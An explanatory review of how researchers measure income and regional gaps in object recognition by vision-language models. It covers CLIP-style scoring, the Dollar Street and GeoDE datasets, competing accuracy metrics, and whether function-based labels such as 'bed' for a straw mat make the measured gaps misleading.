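# Measuring regional and income gaps in image recognition by vision-language models

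## The photographs, the models and the claim of bias

Developers train vision-language models on images and text together, so that the models can match the two or answer questions about an image. These models score lower on photographs of everyday objects from poor homes than from rich ones, and lower on photographs from Africa than from Europe. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, found the same pattern in commercial image-recognition services, and later researchers have kept finding it. Many of them conclude that the models are biased, some that the bias is cultural, and most that it is unfair to the people whose belongings the models misidentify. The difference in scores is easy to reproduce, but it is harder to establish what it is evidence of, because that depends on how people took the photographs, chose the labels and counted the answers.

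### How a model puts a name to a photograph

Many of the tests use contrastive models, of which the best known is CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021. A contrastive model has two parts. An image encoder turns a photograph into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At each step they took a batch of 32,768 pairs and compared every image in it with every text, which makes about a billion comparisons. They then adjusted both encoders so that the vectors of true pairs moved closer together and the vectors of mismatched pairs moved apart. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u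 and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The model learns only from which text came with which image in the training data, without being given a list of objects.

The catalogue comes in at the test. In zero-shot classification a model chooses a label for an image from a list of label texts, without training on examples of those labels. The researcher puts each label into a template, for which *Generative Models* (2026), a recent overview of the field, gives the example "A photo of a {object}". The text encoder turns the K finished phrases into K vectors and the image encoder turns the photograph into one more. The model computes the cosine similarity s between the photograph and each phrase, and converts the K similarities into probabilities:

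p(label k) = exp(s(k)/τ) / [exp(s(1)/τ) + … + exp(s(K)/τ)]

The model's answer is the label with the highest probability. The temperature, τ, controls how sharply the model separates labels with similar scores. Radford and colleagues had the model learn τ during training, but kept it from multiplying the similarities by more than 100. At that limit, a 0.03 advantage in cosine similarity makes one label about twenty times as probable as another, so a small difference in similarity can make an answer look confident.

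The probabilities for the listed labels add up to one, so they show how well each label fits relative to the others, not whether any of them fits. The model also cannot answer with a word that the researcher left out. If the list has "bed" but not "hammock", the model will label a photograph of a hammock "bed" or something less accurate. Researchers often make the test more lenient by counting top-k accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's k highest-ranked answers. The usual choices are k = 1 and k = 5.

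Generative models, which most people now use when they show a photograph to a chatbot, work differently. They also use an image encoder to turn the photograph into vectors, but these go into a language model together with a question such as "What is this object?". The language model then writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on the image, the question and the words so far. It has no list of labels to choose from unless the question includes one. The answer may be "a bed", "a woven cot" or two sentences about the room, and somebody has to decide whether it agrees with the label. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI first tried to train CLIP in a similar way, by predicting the exact words of each caption. They dropped the idea because this model learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a much cruder text predictor, and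 a contrastive objective was four times more efficient again.

This literature also includes results from two older kinds of system, and authors often cite these results as if they were about vision-language models. Ordinary classifiers assign labels from a fixed set, typically the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. Other image encoders learn from images alone, and a researcher has to train a classifier on top of them before they can assign labels. In both cases, someone has to match the labels of the test photographs to the labels the system uses.

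### Dollar Street

The photographs in most of these tests come from Dollar Street, a collection of pictures of household items from homes around the world, each tagged with country and household income. Anna Rosling Rönnlund invented it at Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that teaches the public about global development, to show how the same need looks at different incomes, not to test computers. She had spent fifteen years turning statistics into charts. In Gapminder's *Dollar Street*, she explains that the charts showed global trends well enough but did not make everyday life at different incomes understandable, and that "it seemed natural to use photos as data". The site lines up homes along an imaginary street, from the poorest on the left to the richest on the right. Time's *This Designer Wants to Prove the World Isn’t as Divided* uses toothbrushes as an example. The poorest people clean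 their teeth with a twig or a finger, families with a little more income share a plastic brush, those with more have a brush for each person, and the richest have electric brushes.

A photographer spends up to a day in each home and works through a list of things to photograph. Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues (2022) turned the website into a dataset for machine learning, and they describe in *The Dollar Street Dataset* how the households were found. Gapminder used health and population surveys to tell photographers what sort of household to look for. The photographers approached families themselves, often with a local helper, and could offer a small gift such as a family portrait but no money. Because photographers sought out the households and included only willing families, the collection is not a random sample of any country.

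Each photograph is labelled with one or more "topics". The research version of the dataset has 289 topics, all listed in its datasheet, *Dollar Street Dataset* (2022). Some are plain objects ("toilet paper", "wall clock"). Others are activities ("get water", "brushing teeth"), places, or things that can't be identified from a photograph ("next big thing you are planning to buy"). A few topics are assigned by use instead of appearance. For example, in a home where people clean their teeth with their fingers, a picture of a hand can be labelled "toothbrush". The number of images per topic ranges from 1 to 3,366, with a median of 110. To score a classifier that could output only ImageNet's classes, Gaviria Rojas and colleagues had to pair "get water" with "water jug" and "ceiling" with "tile roof". The classifier could therefore be marked correct on a photograph of a concrete ceiling only if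 it answered "tile roof".

Gapminder's income figure is meant to measure what each adult in the home can consume in a month, so rice that a family grows and eats counts as income. According to Gapminder's *How the Household’s Incomes on Dollar Street are calculated*, the family tells the photographer what it has, and Gapminder divides the amount by a weighted head count, in which the first adult counts as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child as 0.3. It then converts the result into US dollars at 2011 purchasing power to adjust for price differences between countries. Two parents and a child who together consume $900 a month therefore appear at $500, since 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8. MLCommons, the industry body that hosts the research version, describes the same number on its download page, *Dollar Street*, as total household income, which would make such a family look poorer than it is.

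Gapminder advises readers to treat the income figures with caution. The true value could easily be 25% higher or lower, and the estimates are worse for poor families, whose transactions seldom leave a record. Where a reported income looked wrong, Gapminder sometimes corrected it using the possessions shown in the photographs, and it never lists a family with a car below $240 a month. So for some homes, the recorded income depends partly on the photographs. Researchers group the homes by this income figure. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) uses quartiles with about equal numbers of images, while other studies use low, medium and high income groups.

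Country is simpler to record, though the coverage is lopsided. In the research version India has 4,704 images and Canada 45, with a median of 407 per country. Asia supplies 17,080 images, the Americas 7,702, Africa 7,516 and Europe 6,181. (The regional table in Gaviria Rojas and colleagues swaps Asia and the Americas; their own country counts add up to the figures given here.)

Papers on Dollar Street give different sizes for it, mostly because the website kept growing and researchers copied it at different times and cut it down for different purposes. Before there was an official download, researchers scraped the pages themselves, as in *Classification for everyone* (2023). Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, kept only the photographs whose labels they could match to ImageNet's, and removed repeated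 images. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues started from a larger website but left out photographs with incomplete records, with licences that forbid commercial use, or with consent forms older than current privacy law. The site has since grown to 469 families in 67 countries, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2025), a public directory of such projects.

| Copy of Dollar Street | Homes | Countries | Images | Labels |
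|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVries and colleagues | 264 | 54 | 20,455 | 117 of 135 classes |
| Goyal and colleagues | 289 | 54 | 15,222 | 94 ImageNet classes |
| Gaviria Rojas and colleagues | 404 | 63 | 38,479 | 289 topics |
| *Classification for everyone* | over 264 | 50 | about 30,000 | 131 classes |

The number 289 is easy to misread because it counts households in one copy of Dollar Street and topics in another. Some papers have also mixed up the versions. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) describes 38,000 images from 54 countries, which combines the image count of the research version with the country count of an older copy. *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (2024) uses photographs downloaded in the summer of 2023 but gives the 2019 count of 264 homes. These errors don't by themselves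 affect a paper's results. But two gaps measured "on Dollar Street" may come from different homes, objects and label lists, and in that case a change from one to the other is weak evidence about the models' progress.

### GeoDE

The main alternative to Dollar Street is GeoDE, a crowdsourced set of 61,940 object photographs in 40 classes from six world regions. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people to photograph things such as bags, stoves and front doors. The instructions asked for new, well-lit pictures of a single, unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the frame, which removes much of the clutter and darkness of real homes. Each region draws mainly on three or four countries (Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa for Africa), and regions and classes are roughly balanced. Each image cost $1.08. GeoDE doesn't record household incomes, so it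 can show regional gaps but nothing about poverty. The team also picked object classes that seemed likely to look different across the world, so the set is a demanding test but doesn't represent the average household object well. CLIP labelled 85.8% of the European photographs correctly and 78.7% of the African ones.

### The study that started the debate

Concern about geography in image recognition slightly predates the Dollar Street tests. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) traced the origin of photographs in ImageNet and Open Images, another large public collection. Of the photographs they could place, about 45% in ImageNet and 32% in Open Images came from the United States, compared with about 1% from China and 2% from India. A classifier trained on Open Images also gave lower confidence scores to photographs of bridegrooms from Ethiopia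 and Pakistan than to ones from the United States and Australia.

DeVries and colleagues, a team at Facebook's research laboratory, then brought in household income. They tested the February 2019 versions of five commercial services, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and a sixth system trained on public data. From Dollar Street's 135 classes they removed 18 abstract ones, such as "most loved item". Each commercial service returned its own words rather than choosing from a list written by the researchers, so the team asked annotators to compare the system's top five answers with the photograph and its Dollar Street label and decide whether any matched. All the annotators lived in the United States. DeVries and colleagues acknowledged that this could bias the judgements, but reported that the effect was very small in their own spot checks.

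They divided the photographs by household income into bins of about 2,372 images each. Averaged over the six systems, accuracy on photographs from homes below $50 a month was roughly 10 points lower than on those from homes above $3,500, and each system showed the same trend. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives the error rate, rather than the accuracy, as about 10% lower for the poorest homes, which would mean that the systems did better there. The results section and its chart clearly show the opposite.

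The introduction reports a gap of 15 to 20 points between countries, with the United States ahead of Somalia and Burkina Faso. The evidence for this gap is weaker than for the income result. The preprint's results section reports a gap of about 15 points for the six systems generally, but in the version that DeVries and colleagues published at a workshop, the same sentence refers only to Amazon's service. The samples are also small. Somalia has 52 photographs in the research version of Dollar Street, where a typical home supplies about 118. If the 2019 copy was similar, the Somali score may describe a single home. Goyal and colleagues noted more generally three years later that individual countries in Dollar Street have too few households to support a meaningful margin of error.

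Some of the supporting evidence is better. Because poor homes and non-Western homes overlap, DeVries and colleagues repeated the income analysis on 2,221 photographs from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, so country of origin cannot explain the whole trend. A proprietary Facebook system, which the team had no commercial reason to make look bad, produced a similar map of high and low scores. The gap also varied widely by object, exceeding 20 points, at least twice the overall figure, for beds, kitchens, stoves, refrigerators and about sixteen other classes.

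A pair of photographs of soap came to represent the study. One comes from a home in Nepal with an income of $288 a month, and Microsoft's service labelled it food, cheese, bread, cake and sandwich. The other comes from a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, and two of the six systems gave "soap dispenser" as a label. The systems did less well on the British photograph than this contrast suggests, because Microsoft's service missed the soap there too. Its only labels were toilet, design, art and sink, of which "sink" is reasonable for a photograph of a bathroom.

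The 2019 services no longer exist, but recent work suggests that better models alone have not closed the gap. *STAMP* (2026) presents a method for predicting how well an image model will do on unfamiliar data, and includes a test on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The models that the method ranked highest improved in every income group, but their absolute gains in accuracy were larger for higher-income homes. However, these images cover only incomes from $210 to $1,841 a month, so they exclude the homes below $50 and above $3,500 that DeVries and colleagues compared.

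### From a lower score to an unfair model

DeVries and colleagues held that recognition systems should work equally well for everyone, "irrespective of their cultural background or socio-economic status", and were quick to describe the gaps they measured as biases. Later papers have moved from measurement to judgement more directly. *DINOv2* (2023), which introduced an image encoder trained without text, reports a difference of 31.7% between high-income and low-income households under the heading of fairness, and concludes that the model has "significant biases" toward wealthy Western homes. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) treats poor performance on low-income and non-Western images as a matter of cultural representation, and responds by relabelling Dollar Street according to what objects are for.

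The conclusion may be right, but a lower score does not deliver it unaided. Written out in full, the argument needs seven premises.

1. The score registers recognition. A model that earns the point has recognised the object, and a model that misses it has failed to. The British sink shows how this can come apart: an answer may be true of the photograph and still count as an error.

2. The labels mean the same in every group. If "refrigerator" stands for a refrigerator in a rich home and for pots that keep food cool in a poor one, as DeVries and colleagues noticed that it sometimes does, the two homes have set the model different tasks.

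3. The groups are well drawn and large enough. Incomes that may be 25% out, and countries with a handful of homes, can create a gap or hide one.

4. The averages compare like with like. A group's average depends on which objects its photographs show. If one group has more pictures of things that are hard to name anywhere, its score will be lower even when the model treats each kind of object alike.

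5. The gap comes from the model and its training. Dim light, clutter or an object half out of the frame could lower the score of any system, and of a person too.

6. The gap is cultural. Somebody who reads the Nepalese soap as a cultural object has to explain why it is not simply a cheap one. Dollar Street records income and country, and has no entry for culture.

7. Unequal recognition is unfair. This premise is about ethics, and no accuracy figure can establish it. It needs an account of who uses the model, what an error costs them, and what they could reasonably expect.

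The premises support different parts of the claim, so it matters which one fails. The score, the labels, the groups and the averages together support the factual statement that the model recognises the same kinds of thing less often in some homes than in others. If that is false, there is no gap to explain. If the gap comes from the model and its training, it is also grounds for criticising the model and the people who chose the training data. The last two premises, about culture and unfairness, are independent of each other. A photo app that mislabels poor people's kitchens may treat those people unfairly even if the whole difference comes from poverty rather than culture. A model may also miss the name of a regional cooking pot for entirely cultural reasons, in an application where nobody is worse off for it.

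## What counts as recognising an object

A gap in accuracy is a gap in recognition only if a model has to recognise objects to score well. Researchers who test contrastive models on photographs of household objects mostly use one of four scores, which measure different abilities. They can calculate all four from one table with a row for each photograph and a column for each label. The entry s(i, t) is the cosine similarity between photograph i and the text of label t.

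### Four scores from one table

Top-1 and top-5 accuracy, the two usual forms of top-k accuracy, rank the labels separately for each photograph. Top-5 accuracy is fairer when several labels would fit, but it also makes a random guess more likely to count as correct. GeoDE has 40 classes, so a model that picked five of them at random would be right 12.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single guess.

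The raw similarity score is the similarity between a photograph and its own label, which is one cell of the table. Researchers average it over a group of photographs. The score does not depend on the other labels, so a photograph can score well even if a wrong label scores higher. No particular value marks the point at which the model has recognised the object.

Recall among the N best-scoring images works down a column. The researcher ranks every photograph in the collection by its similarity to one label and keeps the top N, where N is the number of photographs that truly carry the label. The score is the share of those true photographs that made it into the top N. Specialists in information retrieval call it R-precision, because precision (the share of retrieved images that are correct) and recall are equal when the number retrieved equals the number of true images. For an income group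 g and a label t:

recall(g, t) = (true images of t from group g in the top N) / (all true images of t from group g)

If a photograph is so dim that its similarity to every label drops by 0.02, its top-1 and top-5 results stay the same because the labels keep the same order. But its raw similarity score falls, and it may drop out of the top N. If the phrase "toilet paper" instead gains 0.02 with every photograph, R-precision for toilet paper stays the same, but top-1 accuracy may change because the model will label more photographs as toilet paper. Two researchers using the same model and photographs can therefore correctly report different gaps if they use different measures.

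The scores also suit different uses. An app that names whatever is in front of the camera compares labels for one photograph (a row), while an image search for "toilet paper" compares photographs for one label (a column). If the first search results all come from rich homes, the search is faulty, but the same model may still correctly name toilet paper in a photograph from a poor home.

### Rich and poor homes in the same search

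In R-precision, photographs from rich and poor homes compete for the same N places. In an invented collection, four photographs carry the topic "toilet paper", two from rich homes and two from poor ones, so N is 4. A fifth photograph shows a kitchen roll in a rich home, and all other photographs score below 0.20. A second version of the model scores the two toilet paper photographs from rich homes 0.04 higher and leaves all other scores unchanged.

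| Photograph | Similarity to "toilet paper", version 1 | Similarity to "toilet paper", version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Toilet paper, rich home A | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Toilet paper, rich home B | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Toilet paper, poor home A | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Toilet paper, poor home B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Kitchen roll, rich home | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Version 1's top four contains both photographs from poor homes, one of the two from rich homes, and the kitchen roll. In version 2, the photograph from rich home B enters the top four and displaces the one from poor home B. Recall for poor homes falls from 100% to 50%, although the model scores their photographs exactly as before. Overall recall stays at 75%. The 50-point gap that favoured poor homes now favours rich homes, purely because the model improved on rich homes.

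A researcher could remove this competition by searching each group separately. For the poor homes, N would be 2, and both versions of the model would find both photographs of toilet paper. This would measure how well the model distinguishes toilet paper from other things in poor homes, but not what a person searching the whole collection would see.

### CLIP on Dollar Street in 2023

In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Joan Nwatu, Oana Ignat and Rada Mihalcea at the University of Michigan used both raw similarity and R-precision. They took the research version of Dollar Street, removed 19 subjective topics such as "idols" and "things I wish I had", and put each remaining topic into a phrase like "This is a photo of a toilet". Their main model was ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP.

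Similarity rose with household income, with a Spearman correlation of 0.35. Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Squaring 0.35 gives about 0.12, so income accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in the photographs' ranks. Nwatu and colleagues call this a moderate association, which seems right. They repeated the comparison of income quartiles with two larger encoders.

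| Encoder | Poor | Low-mid | Up-mid | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 0.233 | 0.250 | 0.257 | 0.256 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.259 | 0.282 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| ViT-G/14 | 0.321 | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

In all three encoders, the average stops rising at the up-mid quartile. With ViT-B/32, about 70% of the increase comes between the poor and low-mid quartiles. So CLIP does about equally well on the two richest groups, somewhat worse on the low-mid group, and worst on the poorest homes.

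R-precision turned these small differences into large ones. CLIP missed 86.5% of the photographs from the poor quartile. The 13.5% it found is well above chance, since the median topic has 110 photographs in a collection of more than 38,000 and a random draw would find about 0.3% of them. But the test is strict. A photograph of a typical topic has to rank in the top 0.3% of the whole collection to count as found, so a slight loss of similarity can push it out.

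The contrast was sharpest for "toilet paper", where recall rose from 7.3% in the poor quartile to 36.7%, 69.9% and 86.5% in the rich one. Some of the poor homes' "toilet paper" is grass, a leaf or a newspaper, so a low rank for those pictures does not necessarily mean that CLIP failed to recognise what they show. Recall for "toilet" and "wardrobe" was also above 80% in the rich quartile and below 15% in the poor one. Of the 199 topics with photographs from all four quartiles, 137 showed a similar trend. For a few topics, recall was highest in the poorest homes.

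Competition between photographs, as in the toilet-paper example above, probably does not explain the entire recall gap. The poor quartile also has the lowest average raw similarity score in all three encoders, and a photograph's raw score does not depend on the other photographs. Competition may still have widened the gap, but Nwatu and colleagues searched the whole collection at once rather than each quartile separately, so their results cannot show by how much.

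In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, now with Longju Bai, repeated both measurements on CLIP and on SigLIP 2, a contrastive model that Google released in 2025. Higher-income homes still had the advantage with the ordinary topics. When the team replaced each topic with a function label, such as "object that provides a place to sleep" for "bed", the recall gap between the richer and poorer halves of the collection shrank by a median of 6 points per topic in CLIP and 11 points in SigLIP 2. However, overall recall fell in CLIP. A phrase that combined topic and function ("A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils") almost eliminated the relation between income and similarity in CLIP. It raised recall in the poorer quartiles and lowered it slightly in the richer ones, as one would expect when only a fixed number of photographs can be selected.

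These experiments changed the text without retraining any model, so a retrieval gap reflects both the model and the phrases used. The 2023 team had already begun to explore this in *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024), which added languages, locations and economic cues to the phrases to see how retrieval of lower-income photographs changed.

### What can go wrong with the scores

Raw similarity has no fixed scale. Nwatu and colleagues defend their use of absolute scores by pointing to LAION, a large public collection of image-text pairs, whose creators asked people to check examples and then chose 0.30 as the similarity at which a text is relevant to an image. This threshold gives strange results for the quartile averages above, which are all below 0.30 with ViT-B/32, even for the richest quartile, and all above it with ViT-G/14, even for the poorest. The lack of a fixed scale also means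 the table cannot show whether larger encoders are more biased. The difference between rich and poor grows from 0.023 to 0.042, but the largest encoder's scores may all be more spread out.

Similarities may also differ between topics. If, in every kind of home, photographs of toilets get higher similarities than photographs of people fetching water, a group with more toilet photographs will have a higher average. R-precision avoids both problems because it only compares photographs for the same label and the same encoder, so it is the better evidence in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, despite the competition between homes.

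Top-1 accuracy has a different weakness on Dollar Street, where tags overlap. One photograph may carry both "spices" and "adding spices to food while cooking". In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) matched 96 topics to ImageNet classes and noted that the resulting tags are "not mutually exclusive". Their SigLIP model, trained on English texts, got about 49% of the Dollar Street photographs right, compared with 92% on GeoDE, where each photograph shows one object from a short list. On Dollar Street, it scored 29.9% on photographs from homes with incomes below $200 a month and 62.4% on those from the richest group.

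Some of the errors behind the 49% may be reasonable answers that the scoring did not accept. If a share q of the photographs has two equally good labels and the scorer accepts only one, a model that recognises everything but has to guess which label is accepted will score 1 − q/2 on average. This ceiling can create an apparent income gap. Suppose that half of the poor homes' photographs and a fifth of the rich homes' had two good labels, perhaps because people in poor homes cook and sleep in the same room. The model would then score 75% on the poor homes and 90% on the rich ones. If photographs with two good labels were more common among the rich homes, the ceiling would instead hide part of a real gap. Pouget and colleagues do not report how the overlaps are distributed by income.

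The remedy is to accept any correct label. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 ImageNet photographs and found that 38% showed objects from more than one class. When they corrected the labels and accepted any that applied, the SigLIP models gained three to four points and the generative models six to eleven. Classifiers trained on ImageNet gained almost nothing, presumably because they had already learned which of several possible labels its annotators tended to choose. A similar correction on Dollar Street would remove the 32.5-point gap between the richest and poorest groups in *No Filter* only if it helped the poorest group far more than the richest.

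A model can also score well by matching only part of a label. CLIP often treats a phrase as a bag of words and responds to any one of them. Nwatu and colleagues noticed that photographs tagged "get water" scored relatively well when water was visible, even as a lake or a puddle, whether or not the model had recognised that somebody was fetching it. Function labels had the same problem in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, where a search for an object that cleans dishes returned cooking utensils.

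In the water example, the error favours poor homes, because people who fetch water from a lake are more likely to have one in the picture. Correcting it would widen the measured gap. The error does not seem to have helped poor homes much in the retrieval test, where CLIP found 2.0% of the poor quartile's "get water" photographs and 21.9% of the up-mid quartile's. For other topics, the shortcuts could favour rich homes. For instance, a model might pick out a bathroom photograph by its tiles and get credit for recognising the toilet.

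### When the model answers in its own words

With a generative model, the researcher first has to mark each reply right or wrong. The researcher can ask the model to choose from a few options or from the complete list of labels, or ask an open question and compare the reply with the image's label.

Kisel and colleagues compared all of these on ImageNet. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, four options per photograph. When they picked the three wrong options at random, it scored 99.6%. When they chose wrong options that another classifier tended to confuse with the right one, it scored 90.7%. With all 1,000 class names in the question, it scored 74.7% on the same photographs. If the photographs came in equal numbers from rich and poor homes, an average of 99.6% would allow a gap of at most about 0.8 points between the two groups. A near-perfect multiple-choice score for every income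 group would therefore be weak evidence that a model treats them equally.

Models given a complete list of class names sometimes give an answer that isn't on it. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, did this for 26.8% of the photographs, and GPT-4o did it for 5.3%. Earlier researchers had counted such answers as errors. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text encoder to find the class name closest in meaning to the model's answer, which raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%. They also treated pairs such as "laptop" and "notebook computer" as the same answer.

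Their results for open questions depended on the same step. Earlier studies looked for the exact class name in the model's reply and concluded that models did worse without a list. With matching by meaning, LLaVA-OneVision rose to 62.0% on open questions, well above its result with the list, while GPT-4o still did better with the list. The format also changed which model did better. InternVL3.5, another open model, beat LLaVA-OneVision by 21 points when both were given the list and no matching was used, but trailed it by 3 points on open questions.

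The most detailed scoring of free text on Dollar Street comes from Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*. They asked six generative models "What object is in this image?" in English, and asked five of them the same question in Chinese. Another language model, Prometheus 2, was given each reply and the correct labels, but not the photograph. It marked the reply from 1 to 5, where 3 meant an object similar to the one in the label and 5 the same object. Each reply was marked five times and counted as correct if the marks averaged at least 3, which is lenient because a similar object is enough. A reply had to match only one of a photograph's tags, which removes much of the problem of overlapping tags.

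The team also asked people to judge samples of the replies. For replies in English, the two human judges agreed with each other 83% of the time and with the model judge 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.51 between the two humans and 0.65 between the humans and the model. The model judge was therefore about as reliable as a person. Humans and the model judge agreed less often on photographs from China (86%) than on those from the United States (91%). If the model judge's mistakes tend to go in one direction, this could distort the measured gaps, which were not much larger than that five-point difference.

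With English questions, all six models did better on photographs from the United States, Canada and Britain than on photographs from China, by 6.0 to 11.6 points. The results with Chinese questions show that a gap can be misleading on its own. Qwen-VL went from doing 9 points better on the Western photographs to doing 2.5 points better on the Chinese ones, but its accuracy fell on both. It fell from 60.8% to 54.1% on the Chinese photographs and from 70.0% to 51.6% on the Western ones.

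Ananthram and colleagues measure bias as Western accuracy divided by East Asian accuracy, a ratio that can be similar at very different levels of accuracy. A version of LLaVA built on the Mistral language model had a ratio of 1.13 in English, where it was right about three-quarters of the time or more, and 1.16 in Chinese, where it was right less than 1% of the time. The gap in accuracy can also grow while the ratio stays the same. In *STAMP*, for example, richer homes had larger absolute gains, but the gains were proportional across income groups. If two groups go from 30% and 60% to 36% and 72%, the ratio stays at 2 but the gap grows from 30 points to 36.

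The size of the ratio also depends on whether it compares accuracies or error rates. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained on English texts misnamed 11.5% of GeoDE's African photographs and 6.8% of its European ones. Its accuracy was only 1.05 times as high on the European photographs, but its error rate was 1.7 times as high on the African ones. The error rate is probably more informative for someone who depends on the model.

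Ananthram and colleagues compared free-text results across regions, using generative models from 2023, but did not separate homes by income. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the same generative models on the same Dollar Street or GeoDE photographs in several answer formats and compared the gaps. Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues used both open and multiple-choice questions in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, but they asked the models to guess the country where a photograph was taken, not to name an object.

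The ImageNet results give some idea of what such a study might find. Models gave answers outside the list more often when none of its labels fitted the photograph. GPT-4o's rate rose from 5.3% to 16.4%, and that of Qwen3-VL, a newer open model, from 10.5% to 24.2%. If poor homes contain more objects that are missing from the list, a rule that marks every answer outside it wrong will widen the measured gap. Open questions let the model use a better word, but then the result depends on whether the judge accepts it. For example, a model might correctly call a Nepali bed a "charpai", and a judge that doesn't recognise the term as a kind of bed may mark the answer wrong and add to the gap.

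## Whether a label means the same thing in rich and poor homes

A charpai is a kind of bed, so a judge who rejects that word for a photograph labelled "bed" has made a mistake. Other photographs in Dollar Street are harder to judge because the label does not name the object in the picture. *Culture Affordance Atlas* describes a straw mat labelled "bed" in a Malawian home with an income of $39 a month, charcoal labelled "toothpaste" in another Malawian home with an income of $84 a month, and clay pots labelled "refrigerator". A model that answered "straw mat", "charcoal" and "clay pot" would identify all three objects correctly, but a scorer who went by the labels would give it no points.

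### Names and uses

A label can name an object or state its use. The difference rarely matters in a rich home, where the family keeps its food cold in a refrigerator and cleans its teeth with toothpaste. A poor family may instead use an everyday object for a purpose for which richer families buy a special product, and then a label that states the object's use doesn't match its name.

Whether "straw mat" is an error depends on what the researcher asked. If the question was "What object is in this image?", the model is right and the label "bed" is wrong. If the question was what the family uses the object for, "straw mat" is true but doesn't answer it. In zero-shot classification, Dollar Street's topics include no label for mats, so the model can choose "bed" only by inferring that someone sleeps on the mat. A pillow in the picture would help. If the mat is rolled up against a wall, a person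 who had never visited the home would probably get it wrong too.

Human judges still face this difficulty. An annotator for DeVries and colleagues who saw a clay pot, the label "refrigerator" and the answer "pot" had to decide whether the label or the answer was correct.

The same object can also carry different labels. Charcoal appears under "stove/hob" in a home in Togo, because the family cooks with it, and under "toothpaste" in a home in Malawi. Nothing about the charcoal itself distinguishes the two uses, so a model could get both labels right only from the surroundings.

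A model is still wrong under any reading of the label if it calls the straw mat a wall or fails to recognize a charpai as a bed.

People name some objects by their use, but not all. Somebody who sleeps on a straw mat may well call it a bed, while few people would call a clay pot used for cooling a refrigerator. Owners of the same kind of object may also disagree about its name. According to *Bridging the Digital Divide*, the team behind GeoDE at first received too few photographs of stoves because some workers did not think of their own cooking appliances as stoves, and the team had to clarify the definition.

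Stoves also caused problems in *GeoDiv* (2026), which measures how much image generators' pictures vary across countries. It used a model to answer fixed questions about each picture, such as whether a stove's body was stainless steel or painted metal, and whether it had gas burners, electric coils or a flat glass top. Many traditional stoves fit none of these descriptions. The model could answer "none of the above", and did so more often for stoves than for any other object, in 5.5% of cases on average across four image generators and GeoDE's photographs. Recognition tests seldom include this option, so when an object fits none of the labels well, they usually count the mismatch as the model's error.

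### What the labels were for

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues describe Dollar Street's pictures as "tagged by function". The label "refrigerator" therefore probably refers to whatever the family could show when the photographer reached that item on Gapminder's list. The dataset's datasheet, *Dollar Street Dataset*, instead describes the labels as a list of the objects shown in each image and states that the team removed known sources of error. A researcher who read only the datasheet would reasonably assume that a picture labeled "toothbrush" shows a toothbrush.

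Labelling by use is clearly the better choice for a public exhibition, where visitors are supposed to be surprised. TED's *What our toothbrushes tell us about inequality* introduces one of the "toothbrush" photographs with the heading "No plastic, no bristles". The label "toothbrush" becomes a problem when a researcher uses it as an answer key.

The problem is more obvious for topics that depend on a family's feelings or plans, such as "most loved item", and researchers have long removed these. In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, one household's next big purchase is a couch and another's is a cow, so the photographs share no visible feature. The 19 topics that Nwatu and colleagues removed also include "icons", "youth culture" and "looking over the shoulder".

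Which labels to remove is partly a matter of taste. One study removed "latest furniture bought" but kept "nicest shoes", although no photograph can show whether the family owns a nicer pair. *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, the published version of a 2023 paper by Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, kept "latest furniture bought", which turned out to be one of the ten classes with the widest gaps between regions. These filters keep "toothbrush" and "refrigerator" because those labels sound like ordinary objects.

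### Relabelling the photographs by function

*Culture Affordance Atlas* addresses this problem by giving every photograph a function label as well as an object name. The idea goes back to the psychologist James Gibson, who used "affordances" to mean the actions an object makes possible for a person.

Nwatu and colleagues removed 21 subjective topics and kept 270. They gave GPT-4o the example "A bed is an object that provides a place to sleep" and had it write a similar sentence for each topic. They then deleted the topic's name from each sentence to get a function label. LLaVA, an open generative model, captioned each photograph, and a GPT-4 model identified the object in the caption that served that function. The Malawian photograph kept its topic, "bed", and gained the object name "straw mat". The team rewrote 1,458 object names by hand, about 4% of the number of photographs.

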